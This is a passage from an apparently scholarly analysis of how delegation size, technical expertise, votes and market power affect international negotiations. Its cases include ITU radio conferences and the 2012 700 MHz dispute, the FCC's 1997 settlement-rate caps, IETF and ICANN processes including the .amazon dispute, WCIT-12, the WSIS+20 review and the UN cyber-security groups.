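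A state that does speak still needs others to agree with it. In *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, Häge followed the 2006 negotiation of an air-quality law in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU legislation. The Council's staff recorded in footnotes which of the 25 states wanted which changes. Häge checked at several stages whether the text included each requested change, at least in part, which gave him 389 observations.

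A position with one supporter had a 21% chance of getting into the text, compared with 75% for a position with 16 supporters. Häge could not tell whether the number of supporters or their combined economic size mattered more, because the two were correlated. The pattern also doesn't prove that support caused the success, because a sensible amendment is likely both to attract more supporters and to survive.

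Häge also found that larger states asked for more. The predicted number of positions was more than five times as high for the state with the largest population as for the one with the smallest. He suggests that small states may hold back because they expect to lose. They might also have fewer specialists to notice problems in a draft, but he had no data on staff to check this. Either way, a state that asks for little can look successful when researchers compare its requests with the result. Weiler's method has the same weakness.

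The number of open positions reached 158 while specialists from the environment ministries worked on the text, and had fallen to 20 by the time ministers took it up. Most of the bargaining therefore took place among people who knew the subject, and an expertise gap could do the most damage at that stage. But although the Council rarely votes, it can adopt laws by a weighted majority, so 16 supporters out of 25 probably count for more there than the same share would at a conference that works by consensus.

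### What carries over to digital negotiations

Less detailed figures exist for digital negotiations. Vlček compared delegations to the main meetings of 17 international organisations between 2014 and 2018. At the ITU's 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference, the average was 12 delegates per member state. The host, South Korea, had 221, the largest delegation in his data. The average was 13 at the UN General Assembly in 2017 and 14 at UNESCO's General Conference that year.

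Across the 17 organisations, as in the climate talks, richer and more interested states sent more people. States that belonged to many regional organisations sent fewer, presumably because they could rely on their partners, so a small delegation can be a deliberate choice.

Koh reports that the United States had 167 delegates at the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference and China had 183, and she thinks this may have been the first time China's delegation was the larger one. The American total included company advisers, although government officials spoke for the country. ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23)* reports over 3,900 delegates from 163 member states at the next conference. About 30 members were therefore absent, even though the Radio Regulations apply to them too. The states present sent at most about 24 delegates each on average, and probably fewer if the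 total includes observers from companies and industry bodies, as ITU's figure of 3,400 for 2019 did. Only registered ITU users can open the full 2023 participant list (ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2023)), which makes it harder to repeat the climate studies for radio.

A large delegation is not enough if the country it represents has not agreed on what it wants. According to SpaceNews, Umair Javed of CTIA, the American wireless industry association, believes domestic disputes over spectrum made the United States less forceful at the 2023 conference. CTIA was a party to those disputes, so he is not neutral. But Koh, who no longer has a significant stake in these conferences, agrees that positions should be settled earlier and makes this her main advice for 2027.

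The coverage problem applies fairly directly to radio conferences, because they also have parallel groups, late-night sessions and decisions by consensus. It should matter less in forums that divide up their work differently. Most states had no seat in the UN's expert groups on cyber security, so the size of their staff made little difference to what they could do there. The IETF has no national delegations, so the nearest equivalent would be the number of people whose employers pay them to take part.

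Weiler's numerical estimates should not be applied to any of these forums. His eight issues were mostly about how much countries should do and who should pay, which a diplomat can follow without being an engineer. A power limit for satellites is harder to judge, so one more specialist at a radio conference could help a country more than one more delegate at the climate talks. Poor countries in digital negotiations may also lack the moral claim that seems to have helped vulnerable states in Cancun. Since radio engineers do much of their work in the years before a conference, even an accurate count of delegates would leave out part of the expertise that shaped the text.

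## Technical studies before the conference: radio spectrum and telecoms

Engineers do most of the work for a radio conference before it opens. Over about four years, they work out which solutions would keep interference tolerable, and the delegations then mostly choose among them. A state that stays out of the studies can still object or vote at the conference, but other people will usually have written the options.

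### From study group to treaty text

Item 1.10 on the 2027 conference agenda, which covers satellite power limits at 71–76 and 81–86 GHz, is following the usual process. The 2023 conference put it on the agenda, and soon afterwards the first session of the preparatory meeting assigned each item to a working party, a group of specialist engineers within one of the ITU's six radio study groups. *Radiocommunication Study Groups* (Buonomo and Soto Romero, 2024) reports that item 1.10 went to Working Party 5C, which deals with fixed links on the ground. Ten other working parties contribute, including specialists in satellites, radio astronomy and how radio waves travel.

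A working party splits its work among smaller groups, and drafting groups write the text. The groups work from members' papers, so an option gets little study unless some member cares enough to write about it. The Asia-Pacific regional group, APT, expects the preparatory report five months before the 2027 conference (APT, 2024). Koh writes that the meeting that completes this report effectively sets the parameters for the negotiation.

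Before the 2012 conference, the studies had ended with a single method for almost every scientific item, such as frequencies for lightning detection and weather satellites. RSPG, a group of spectrum officials that advises the European Commission, reported that some regions at first opposed Europe's solutions on these items. The conference still agreed quickly, on the basis of the methods Europe had proposed. These were easy cases, since few governments have much money at stake in lightning detection, but the lack of a worked-out alternative must have helped Europe.

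Some of the engineers' work becomes law more directly. The study groups' recommendations are voluntary standards, but a conference can make all or part of one binding by writing it into the Radio Regulations, according to ITU News' *WRS-22* (2022).

### Who writes the interference studies

More than 5,000 specialists from companies, governments and other organisations take part in the ITU's study groups. Companies have no vote at a conference, but their staff chair some of the groups. An undated ITU list, *Working Party and Task Group*, names an Apple employee as chair of the working party on spectrum engineering techniques.

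An interference study combines three things: how much power a transmitter sends towards a receiver, how much of it is lost on the way, and how much interference the receiver can tolerate. Together they determine how far apart the two must be. Suppose the signal has to lose another X decibels after the first kilometre, and loses s decibels each time the distance grows tenfold. The required distance in kilometres is then

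distance = 10^(X ÷ s)

Over an unobstructed path, a radio signal weakens by 20 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance. Among buildings, the figure might be 35. If the signal must be 20 decibels weaker at the receiver than it is 1 km from the transmitter, an engineer who assumes a clear path will ask for a separation of 10 km, and one who assumes buildings will ask for 3.7 km. The equipment is the same in both studies, and each assumption is right for some places. A delegation without an engineer would see two papers that look competent and have little basis for choosing between them.

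Elmoghazi Ali, Whalley and Irvine, in *European influence in ITU-R*, argue that this system unintentionally favours Europe. Region 1, one of the ITU's three world regions, covers Europe, Africa, the former Soviet countries and much of the Middle East. Most of the region's engineers who work on the studies come from European countries, so Arab and African states mainly influence general policy. The African common positions for the 2012 conference show that most African countries had no position on most of the agenda. Several interviewees said that before 1992 "you never heard an African country speak".

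A lack of engineers is only one possible reason. Many agenda items concerned amateur radio or science, in which these states had little interest, and few had manufacturers to defend. European expertise is also concentrated, and one interviewee said that only a few countries, such as France, Germany and the United Kingdom, are active in the study groups. The ITU's standards branch has had similar attendance problems. ITU (2018) described African participation in its work as weak and rather erratic, although a regional group for Africa had improved attendance at one study group.

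Elmoghazi Ali and colleagues suggest that Arab and African states should either do their own studies or have a team of ITU staff do them. Using ITU staff would save money but give the secretariat more influence over the text.

### The 2012 dispute over 700 MHz

Low-frequency signals travel far, so a mobile operator can cover a rural area with fewer masts. In 2007 the radio conference identified 698–862 MHz for mobile broadband in the Americas and nine countries in Asia and the Pacific. In Region 1 it identified only 790–862 MHz, because television used the frequencies below that.

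Engineers from the broadcasting and mobile study groups then studied how television and phones could share 790–862 MHz. One person interviewed by Elmoghazi Ali and colleagues said the broadcasters had pressed for this work hoping it would restrict mobile use. The engineers concluded that neighbouring countries needed no new mandatory safeguards, which strengthened the case for mobile use. Even a side with plenty of experts therefore risks weakening its own case when it asks for a study.

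Late in 2011 the United Arab Emirates, supported by Qatar and Kuwait, proposed opening 694–790 MHz to mobile use as well. Mobile companies promoted the idea at an African summit that November and lobbied the regional groups. The band was not on the agenda of the 2012 conference, and the ITU's engineers had not studied it for this purpose. The proposal also came after the last European preparatory meeting, so European governments had no chance to agree on a response.

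When the conference opened in January 2012, Arab and African states asked for an immediate allocation. They argued that the agenda item on the neighbouring band was broad enough to cover it, and that the technical conditions worked out for that band would also work for this one. This meant that they needed few new studies. They also said that other services already occupied much of 790–862 MHz in many African countries, and that equipment would be cheaper if they used the same frequencies as the Americas and Asia.

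The European group, CEPT, objected that the subject was off the agenda and unstudied, and that its members used the band heavily for television. Former Soviet states worried about coordination at their borders and about aircraft navigation systems. European delegates were in an unusually weak position. Their lead in technical studies was of little use on a question that had not been studied. Some delegates flew home at weekends to consult ministers, and many of the broadcasters who would normally have supported them had not come because the subject was not on the agenda. One interviewee said the Europeans felt that "for the first time they are not in control".

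Nigeria reminded the conference that African countries were a majority in Region 1, and the discussion moved towards a vote. The result was uncertain. The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) had 44 member states and the Arab group 22, with some countries in both, while CEPT had 48, and states outside the region could vote too. The conference never voted, but the threat of a vote was effective because a defeat would have badly damaged Europe's credibility.

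The conference chairman came from the United Arab Emirates and also chaired the Arab group. He asked the ITU's radio staff whether the conference could take up a subject that was not on its agenda, and they replied that conferences are sovereign and can discuss any issue. He then called together the representatives of the regional groups and proposed a compromise. Elmoghazi Ali and colleagues say the conference should first have formally decided whether it had the power to add the item, but never did so. The only similar case they know of in recent conferences was in 1995, when a conference under pressure from the American company Teledesic allocated satellite frequencies that were not on its agenda.

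This chairman fits Tallberg's account of how chairs gain influence, since he controlled the procedure, had the staff's advice and wrote the compromise. Companies also seem to have backed the proposal partly because they expected he could steer the debate. But the compromise gave each side something, and it is hard to tell whether another chairman would have produced a different one.

The agreement gave mobile services equal status with television in 694–790 MHz, but only after the 2015 conference, which would also settle the lower edge of the band and the technical conditions. Several European countries put on record that they had agreed with great reluctance. Europe had wanted to discuss the matter in 2015, and RSPG noted that each country could still choose between television and phones. The Arab and African states won the allocation, but Europe had nearly four years to study it before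 it took effect. The 2015 conference confirmed the band, and ITU's *Mobile broadband enabled globally in the 694-790 MHz frequency band* (2015) described the protection for television and aircraft navigation systems as full.

Votes are the best single explanation for the allocation, but some Europeans also had reasons to want it. European companies were among the largest mobile operators and equipment makers and stood to gain if every region used the same frequencies. RSPG describes CEPT as unanimously opposed at first and reports no major split in public, although members sometimes disagreed in private. The interviews suggest that some European regulators sympathised with the proposal. If so, the European side gave way partly because some of its members did not strongly want to block it.

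The main evidence is 27 interviews with participants, including delegates, regulators, ITU staff and companies. The lead author had taken part in ITU radio work for several years, and his later slides carry the name of the regulator of Egypt, one of the proposal's main supporters. His account is not one-sided, though, as he and his colleagues think the Emirati government mainly wanted a leading international role, since its operators already had far more spectrum on average than Germany's. In a shorter article, *World Radiocommunication Conference 12*, El-Moghazi, Whalley and Irvine (2013) called the decision a significant challenge to the ITU's procedures.

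### The frequency plans that followed

An allocation permits a country to use a band for mobile services, but operators also need a plan for dividing it. Most networks then needed a pair of blocks, one for phones to transmit in and one for masts. Europe's existing plan paired 791–821 MHz with 832–862 MHz. The Asia-Pacific plan for the 700 MHz band paired 703–748 MHz with 758–803 MHz, giving operators 45 MHz in each direction. The two plans overlap between 791 and 803 MHz, so no country could use both in full.

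Arab and African states had wanted the band mainly to use the same equipment as other regions, especially Asia. After 2012 some of them proposed adopting the whole Asian plan, and others proposed versions with 40 or 42 MHz in each direction. Their sponsors later withdrew most of the proposals that conflicted with Europe's plan.

The remaining work concentrated on a smaller plan. If the upper block starts at 758 MHz, as in Asia, and must stop at 791 MHz, it can be at most 33 MHz wide. A phone needs a duplexer, a filter that lets it send and receive at the same time. At these frequencies one duplexer covers about 30–35 MHz, and the Asian plan uses two. A plan with 30 MHz each way therefore needs only one, fits beside the European plan and shares part of the Asian equipment range.

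Elmoghazi Ali and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to market power. A country can win the right to use a band through a majority at a conference, but that doesn't oblige manufacturers to make handsets for it. Regulators in countries without phone makers cannot decide what the industry will build, unless their market is as large as China's. European operators and manufacturers were also major suppliers in Arab and African countries.

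Companies, mainly European ones, had also proposed arrangements that overlapped with television below 694 MHz, and most of the proposals in that round were withdrawn too, so this was not simply a case of Europe defeating Africa. The growth of the Asian market had also given Arab and African countries an alternative to European plans, which had often been their only choice. In the terms of the bargaining model, this improved their outside option, though not enough for them to ignore their European neighbours.

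Winning the allocation with their votes also seems to have led African governments to invest in expertise. They needed to move television into 470–694 MHz to free the new band. Their engineers went through 31 rounds of planning, compared with four at the 2006 conference that drew up the original television plan.

### A telephone charge set without a negotiation

A dispute over telephone charges in the 1990s is a clearer example of market power. When someone in the United States phoned abroad, the American carrier paid the foreign operator a per-minute fee, called the settlement rate, to complete the call. Americans called abroad much more than they were called, so by the mid-1990s US carriers were paying foreign operators more than $5 billion a year net. Many poorer countries depended on the income.

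In August 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acting on its own, capped what US carriers could pay for calls to other countries. Its order, *International Settlement Rates*, set the limits at 15 cents a minute for high-income countries, 19 cents for middle-income countries and 23 cents for low-income ones. The poorest countries had until 2003 to adjust.

The FCC's cost model added up the price of the international line, the international exchange and the domestic network that delivers the call. The FCC lacked data on each operator's actual costs, so it used published tariffs and averaged the totals for countries at similar income levels. It argued that these tariffs were, if anything, higher than the true costs.

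Developing countries and their operators replied that the United States had no authority over their charges, and that ITU rules required the two sides to agree on rates. They also said the averages ignored the higher cost of running small networks, and that the payments helped them extend telephone service. In *Cable & Wireless v. FCC* (1999), a US appeals court rejected the challenge. It held that the FCC was regulating American carriers, which it had the power to do, and that the cost model was reasonable.

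The foreign operators knew their own costs better than the FCC did, and better evidence might have won some of them a higher cap. But the size of the American market let the FCC impose the caps, and the governments that objected had no vote on the order. In 2012, by contrast, Europe could not solve the problem alone, because interference crosses borders. The FCC's order probably accounts for only part of the later fall in rates, since competition was already pushing them down.

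### The 2023 conference and preparations for 2027

In 2023 the conference returned to television frequencies, this time 470–694 MHz. The subject was on the agenda, and broadcasters had been preparing since 2015. The requests concerned primary and secondary status. A secondary service must not interfere with a primary one and has no protection from interference by it. Puigrefagut, Sami and Ratkaj describe in the European Broadcasting Union's magazine what each group wanted and got.

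| Group | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European states | Secondary status for mobile services in 470–694 MHz | Granted by a footnote for all CEPT countries except Italy and Spain |
| Arab states | Primary status for mobile services in 614–694 MHz | Granted by a footnote for 11 Arab countries, without protection from neighbours' television |
| A few sub-Saharan African states | Primary status for mobile services | Secondary status in 614–694 MHz for eight African countries |

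Television remained the only primary service across the region, and the 2031 conference will review the band. Puigrefagut and colleagues consider the Arab countries' new status to be secondary in practice. The Arab states therefore got less than in 2012, against opponents who had technical studies ready and attended throughout. This fits the view that preparation matters, but their coalition was also weaker, since only a few sub-Saharan states asked for primary status. The broadcasters also have an interest in crediting their own work.

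Companies were on both sides of other disputes. The conference identified 6,425–7,125 MHz for mobile networks in Region 1. ESPI's *From WRC-23 to the next cycle* (2024) reports that this frustrated large technology companies that wanted the band for Wi-Fi. Operators of low-orbit satellites wanted the 2027 agenda to include a review of the power limits that protect older satellites in high, fixed orbits, but operators of the older satellites and some governments objected. The conference allowed technical studies of the limits, with the results to go to the 2027 conference "without any regulatory consequences". The 2027 conference therefore won't have an agenda item for changing the limits, whatever the studies show.

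*Egypt NTRA on WRC-27* (El-Moghazi, 2025) lists the ranges that phone and equipment makers wanted studied for future mobile networks. All three bands now under study, 4.4–4.8, 7.125–8.4 and 14.8–15.35 GHz, fall within those ranges. Each band was also in a regional group's proposal, so the overlap does not prove that the companies got them onto the agenda. The two higher bands were included even though CEPT supported nothing between 7.125 and 24 GHz.

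Attendance at the study groups is uneven. ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026) counts 422 people attending in person in 2025 at Working Party 4A, which is responsible for several satellite items, and 355 at the mobile networks group. Each of the four groups that model how radio waves travel had between 56 and 65. Interference studies use their models to calculate how much signals weaken over distance, so a country with one good physicist might have more influence in these small groups than in the crowded satellite meetings.

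The ITU also restricts these groups' participant lists, so outsiders cannot easily count participants by nationality. ITU's *Detailed Statistics* (2017) gives some idea, with figures for a workshop on the 2019 conference. Developed countries that attended sent an average of 4.4 people each, other developing countries 3.2 and the least developed countries 1.2. The gap in the study groups may well be wider, because a two-day workshop costs much less to attend than a working party.

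Working Party 4A met for 24 days in Shanghai and 23 in Geneva in 2025. Under its rules, the ITU should help people from developing countries take part where practicable, but it gave no fellowships for study groups because of budget constraints. Delegates can join by video, which has raised attendance since 2020. But the ITU reports that the satellite groups receive so many papers that governments struggle to join the formal and informal discussions where members reach compromises.

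According to Koh, even the United States has struggled to find enough experienced spokespeople for simultaneous negotiations, and people who are good at technical studies are not always good negotiators.

African states now write some of the studies themselves. They want the 2027 conference to allow smaller satellite antennas at 13.75–14 GHz, and the African Telecommunications Union's *Inter-regional Information Session (IRIS) on WRC-27* (2025) cites the union's own studies as evidence that this would not harm existing services. The union also sent four papers on other satellite questions to Working Party 4A in late 2025, but tentatively withdrew two of them because the group had too much work.

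## Open forums that few can staff: internet governance

Only members and their representatives can join the ITU's radio studies. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, let anyone take part in most of their work. But influencing the result takes months or years of close attention, which most people can give only if an employer pays for their time.

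### How engineers agree on a standard

An IETF standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit. Engineers discuss it in a working group, mostly by email, and the authors revise it. The group's chairs look for "rough consensus" rather than hold a vote. They judge whether the group has properly answered the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. *HTTP Cookies*, a 2001 history of one standard, explains that area directors, experienced participants who oversee the groups, then invite comments from the whole IETF. If they approve the draft, the IETF publishes it, though a later standard may replace it.

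Under this process, an objection loses force if the person who raised it doesn't stay to defend it. Suppose an engineer in a small country's ministry points out that a draft would work badly on slow mobile connections, and a supporter of the draft replies a week later with measurements. If the engineer has gone back to other duties by then, the chairs may reasonably conclude that the group has answered the objection. A company that assigns someone to the group full time can reply to every message.

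Companies can also choose not to follow a finished standard. Under the IETF's 1997 standard for cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, browsers were supposed to refuse most cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, unless the user chose otherwise. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the dominant browsers, went on accepting them by default. The engineers who wanted more privacy had prevailed at the IETF, but the two companies' market power had more effect on how users' browsers handled cookies.

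### Who takes part

Fees are a small part of the cost of taking part in the IETF. It has no membership fee, and a remote pass for its week-long meeting in July 2026 cost $270 at the earliest booking rate, with waivers also on offer. Remote passes for a year's three meetings would cost $810 at that rate. If an engineer earning $40,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on one working group, their employer pays $10,000 for that time, about 12 times as much as the passes.

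There is a lot to follow at the IETF. The IETF (2025) counted 138 active working groups, 258 online meetings between its main meetings and 143,903 mailing list messages in 2025, or almost 400 messages a day. About 8,590 people took part in some way. In its survey of participants that year, 53.3% worked in business, 22.2% in academia, 9.2% in civil society and 8.3% in government. Participants speak for themselves in IETF discussions, not necessarily for their employers, but their employers usually decide whether they have time to take part.

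The same survey gives participants' regions, and ICANN (2026) published attendance by region for its June 2026 meeting in Seville.

| Region | IETF survey, 2025 | ICANN meeting, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 41% | 37% |
| North America | 36% | 25% |
| Asia, Oceania and the Middle East | 15% | 20% |
| Africa | 3% | 11% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3% | 6% |

The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because the regions differ slightly and ICANN's total of 1,939 includes its own staff. In both, the African share is far below Africa's share of the world's population, which is almost a fifth.

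Remote access has helped, but it hasn't removed the advantage of living near the venue. More than half of the 1,850 people who signed up for the IETF's March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen registered to attend remotely. But only 212 Africans attended ICANN's Seville meeting in person or online, compared with 593 at its last meeting in Africa. Similarly, 121 Latin Americans attended in Seville, compared with 411 at the last meeting in their region. Some of the extra attendees at regional meetings were probably local newcomers who came once, so these figures don't measure how many people follow the work all year.

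ICANN's Seville meeting had 134 sessions totalling 182.5 hours over four days. A delegate who spent eight hours a day in sessions could have attended about 18% of those hours. ICANN fellowships pay for some people to travel, but a government with one delegate would still miss most of the meeting.

US sanctions also limit the IETF's openness. To comply with them, the IETF requires people to register for meetings under their real names and refuses registrations when it believes they have not.

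### How governments advise ICANN

Governments take part in ICANN mainly through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which advises the board on public policy. According to ICANN (2019), the board must consider this advice and give reasons if it does not follow it. If no government formally objects, the advice has full consensus, and the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60%. The board and the committee must then look for a solution that both accept.

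A small government has considerable influence in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee if it can persuade the others not to object. It also needs to know what the committee will discuss and when, because a single objection deprives the advice of its special status. Since 2016, ICANN's bylaws have required the committee to give reasons for its advice. This makes decisions easier to check, but someone has to write a sound justification.

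### The dispute over .amazon

In April 2012 the company Amazon applied to run .amazon as a top-level domain, the last part of an internet address, like .com. It also applied for the Chinese and Japanese equivalents. ICANN's evaluators scored the application 41 out of 41 and found that "Amazon" was not on the list of geographic names that needed government support.

Brazil and Peru issued an early warning that November. They argued that a private company's control of the name would prevent its use to protect the Amazon region and promote its people's interests. They added that the name matched part of the English name of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO), which represents eight countries in the region, and that the countries concerned had not supported the application.

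The Governmental Advisory Committee discussed the case in Durban in July 2013. Peru's representative wrongly told the meeting that "Amazon" was on the list of protected names, and nobody corrected the error during the session. About 18 delegations spoke in support of Brazil and Peru. The chair asked whether anyone objected to advising against the application, and nobody objected. The committee gave no reasons for its advice, and the rules did not then require any.

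Two outside experts later gave ICANN their views. Luca Radicati di Brozolo, whom the International Chamber of Commerce appointed to assess a separate objection, found no evidence that the company's use of the name would materially harm people in the region. The company had already traded under it for almost two decades, and alternatives such as .amazonia were available. Jérôme Passa, a French law professor, concluded that neither Brazil nor Peru had a legal right to the name. A committee acting for ICANN's board nevertheless rejected the applications in May 2014.

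Amazon took the decision to independent review in 2016. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017) found that the board had treated the governments' advice as a veto, although the rules created only a strong presumption that the board should follow it. It also found that the board should have checked for itself whether there was a good public policy reason behind the advice. The review panel considered only one of the governments' reasons plausible, that the domain might later serve the region's people, and thought the two expert reports undermined that reason. ICANN had to pay the review's costs, about $320,000, and each side paid its own lawyers.

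The ruling greatly improved what Amazon could expect if the talks failed, though it didn't award the company the domain. Before 2017, Amazon got nothing without an agreement. After October 2018, when the board told its staff to resume processing the applications, the company could expect to win without one, so failed talks became correspondingly worse for the governments.

The governments wanted a share in running the domain, including a committee through which they could object to particular names. ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019) describes the company's counter-offer, which was to provide nine names for the eight countries and their organisation to use and to block up to 1,500 names with cultural significance to the region. The company also proposed a joint steering committee, which ACTO complained could only make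 suggestions. ICANN's board accepted the proposal in May 2019, the company signed contracts that December, and the domain went live in May 2020.

In 2021 ACTO declined the reserved names. Brazil's representative told ICANN that the member states had not consented to the award and did not consider themselves bound by it (Murphy, 2022, *Amazon governments not playing ball with Amazon's .amazon*). The governments therefore gained almost nothing in practice from the bargaining, partly because accepting the names might have looked like giving up their claim.

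Agreement among governments explains the 2014 rejection very well. An ICANN executive testified that the applications would have gone ahead if the committee had not advised against them. No government opposed a Brazilian oil company's application for .ipiranga, the name of a famous Brazilian waterway, and the committee gave no advice on it.

Legal standing best explains the reversal. ICANN's rules let an unsuccessful applicant ask an independent panel to review the board's conduct. Only Amazon and ICANN were parties to the case, so Brazil and Peru were not there to defend the reasons that the panel rejected. Their earlier lack of preparation also hurt them. Judge A. Howard Matz, a panel member who disagreed with parts of the ruling, wrote that they could have submitted opinion surveys, statements from native communities and evidence from historians and scientists. If they had, and the committee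 had acknowledged it, he would have upheld the rejection of Amazon's application. But the other two panellists might still have ruled against a board that gave no reasons of its own.

Market power seems to have mattered less directly. Matz noted that Amazon had lobbied several governments before the Durban meeting, including Germany and the United Kingdom, and remarked that "Amazon is Amazon", but the company still lost in Durban. Its wealth made it easier to keep going for seven years. *Amazon beats South America! Dot-brand contracts now signed* (Murphy, 2019) reports that the United States withdrew its support for the committee's position in November 2019, at about the time that Amazon hired David Redl, a former head of the agency that represents the country there. The withdrawal came six months after the board's decision, so it cannot explain that decision, but it made new consensus advice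 against the domain impossible.

In *We, the people in the Amazon, would like you to stop talking*, a Best Bits post, people who live in the region complained that many parties claimed to speak for them but nobody had asked them what they wanted.

### The 2012 telecoms treaty conference

In Dubai in December 2012, ITU members revised the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on phone and data services between countries. Some governments saw a chance to bring internet policy into the ITU, where each state has one vote. Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East wanted more government oversight of the internet, while a group led by the United States did not, according to BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations*.

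The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) brought together 151 states and almost 1,600 delegates, who had two weeks to deal with 1,275 proposals. Opponents of a larger ITU role got some of the wording they wanted. Delegates added a statement that the treaty did not cover the content of communications. They removed the word "spam" from an article on unwanted messages and asked states only to "endeavour to take necessary measures". They also replaced the treaty's detailed provisions on payments and disputes between telephone companies with weaker wording in a resolution (ITU, *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*, 2012).

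The talks broke down over two other texts. One was a resolution stating that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and inviting them to discuss internet policy at the ITU. The American side rejected the direction it set, even though it was not part of the treaty. Late one night the chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked for a "sense of the room" and then treated the resolution as adopted. Delegates argued about whether he had held a vote, as Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) reported.

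The next day delegates voted to add a line to the preamble recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Opponents said that human rights belonged to individuals and that a telecoms conference should not create new rights for states. They lost the vote, and many then refused to sign the treaty.

Of the 144 states entitled to sign the new treaty, 89 did. The ITU's Secretary-General pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people. But the states that did not sign, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe, carried most internet traffic, according to CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints* (2012). They could keep to the 1988 treaty among themselves, and BusinessTech expected the new one to have little effect on telephone companies or consumers.

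Votes therefore decided the treaty's wording, but market power limited what it could change. Europe had been in a weaker position at the radio conference earlier that year, because staying out of an agreement does not stop radio interference. The countries that refused the treaty in Dubai were better placed, because a country that operates much of the internet can more easily do without a treaty on it.

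Expertise explains less of the result. The United States and its allies had plenty of lawyers and engineers, who probably helped to win the concessions on content and spam but could not persuade the majority on the last two texts. Market power was not the only reason for refusing, since Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia also held back and none of them carries much of the world's traffic. Some governments may have agreed with the American argument, and the Secretary-General said that others needed to consult at home before deciding.

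### Whether open forums are fairer

Supporters of open forums argue that the people who build and run networks write better rules for them. Anyone can point out a mistake in an IETF draft, and competing companies have a reason to expose weaknesses in each other's proposals. This partly solves the cheap talk problem, because an official with little time can learn more from a public argument between rivals than from a private briefing by one of them. After the Dubai conference, the American ambassador Terry Kramer argued that governing the internet with companies and civil society would also speed up its growth (Kramer (2012), in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*).

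The Dubai text on unwanted messages offers some support for the view that diplomats write worse rules than engineers. Several delegations complained that its key terms were undefined, and an engineer could not have built a mail filter from it. But this is weak evidence, because the text was meant to set duties for governments, not to instruct computers as a protocol does.

Critics reply that an open forum mostly represents the organisations that can afford to attend. During the UN's 2025 review of internet policy, members of the G77, the coalition of developing countries, complained of a "governance deficit", according to the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2025). They said that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made decisions that affected developing ones. Competition between companies does not fully answer this criticism, because if all the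 engineers in a working group come from countries with fast, cheap connections, none of them may notice that a protocol performs badly elsewhere, and their employers lose nothing if they miss it.

Unequal attendance matters less for technical faults than for questions about ownership or policy. An error in how two computers establish a connection hurts almost everyone, so a rich company's engineer who fixes it also helps users in countries with nobody at the meeting. But engineering skill cannot determine who should own the name of a river basin or whether advertisers may track people by default. On such questions, the people who attend can choose an answer that suits them.

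Moving these questions to the ITU would give poorer states votes but no more engineers. It would also give more say to governments that want to control what their citizens can read. ARTICLE 19 (2012), a free-expression campaign group, reported that many people saw the Dubai treaty as an attempt by governments and the ITU to take over the internet. The stronger case for an intergovernmental forum is that a coalition can block or delay a proposal there even when it cannot write a better one.

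### What the 2025 review changed

States returned to this dispute in December 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society. The summit had led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. Some states wanted a separate part of the forum for governments. The EU and others wanted to protect its mixed membership and supported making it permanent.

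Even following the negotiation took staff time. The drafters produced at least five versions, starting with the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025). The fourth revision, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), was dated 13 December, three days before the meeting opened. Between those two versions, the drafters dropped a preamble phrase recalling the participation of all stakeholders in the preparations. The change probably had no legal effect, but a delegation had to compare the texts line by line to notice it.

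The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December. The text makes the forum permanent and, as a compromise, adds a dialogue between governments that other participants can join. It also calls on the forum to involve more governments and other participants from developing countries, strengthens the forum's secretariat and asks the UN Secretary-General for a proposal on lasting funding, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

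These changes could help a small government follow the debate, especially if more preparation happens between the annual meetings and in national and regional versions of the forum. They do not give it a larger role in writing IETF standards or a vote on ICANN's board. The review also did not settle who will pay for more people to attend. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* lists a task force on financing mechanisms among the tasks the review created, with a report due in 2027.

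## Small expert groups and universal talks: cyber security

States negotiating on a technical subject can limit the talks to a few chosen experts or open them to every government. The UN has tried both for cyber security and cybercrime.

| Forum | Seats | How it decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of Governmental Experts, 2004–2021 | 15 to 25 states | Consensus | Non-binding reports from four of the six groups |
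| Open-ended Working Groups, 2019–2025 | All UN members | Consensus | Non-binding reports, a directory of contacts, a permanent successor |
| Cybercrime committee, 2021–2024 | All UN members | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | A treaty |

The number of seats changes how delegates work. If 25 experts each speak for five minutes on one topic, they need about two hours. The same round among 193 states takes about 16 hours, and a week-long session has only about 30 hours for the whole agenda. A small group can therefore argue aloud over single sentences. In a universal session, most delegates read out a prepared statement, and the chair has to turn the statements into a draft.

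In a small expert group, each state with a seat needs one person who knows the subject very well, while states without a seat need no expert but have no say. When talks are open to all, every government can influence the text, so a shortage of experts puts many more of them at a disadvantage.

### What the expert groups wrote

The UN Secretary-General took regional balance into account when choosing the members of each expert group, and the five permanent members of the Security Council had seats in all six groups. They held a third of the 15 seats in the group that reported in 2013, and Egypt was that group's only African member.

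Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) calls the 2013 report a breakthrough because the 15 states agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in computer networks. The next group, with 20 members, added 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including one against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

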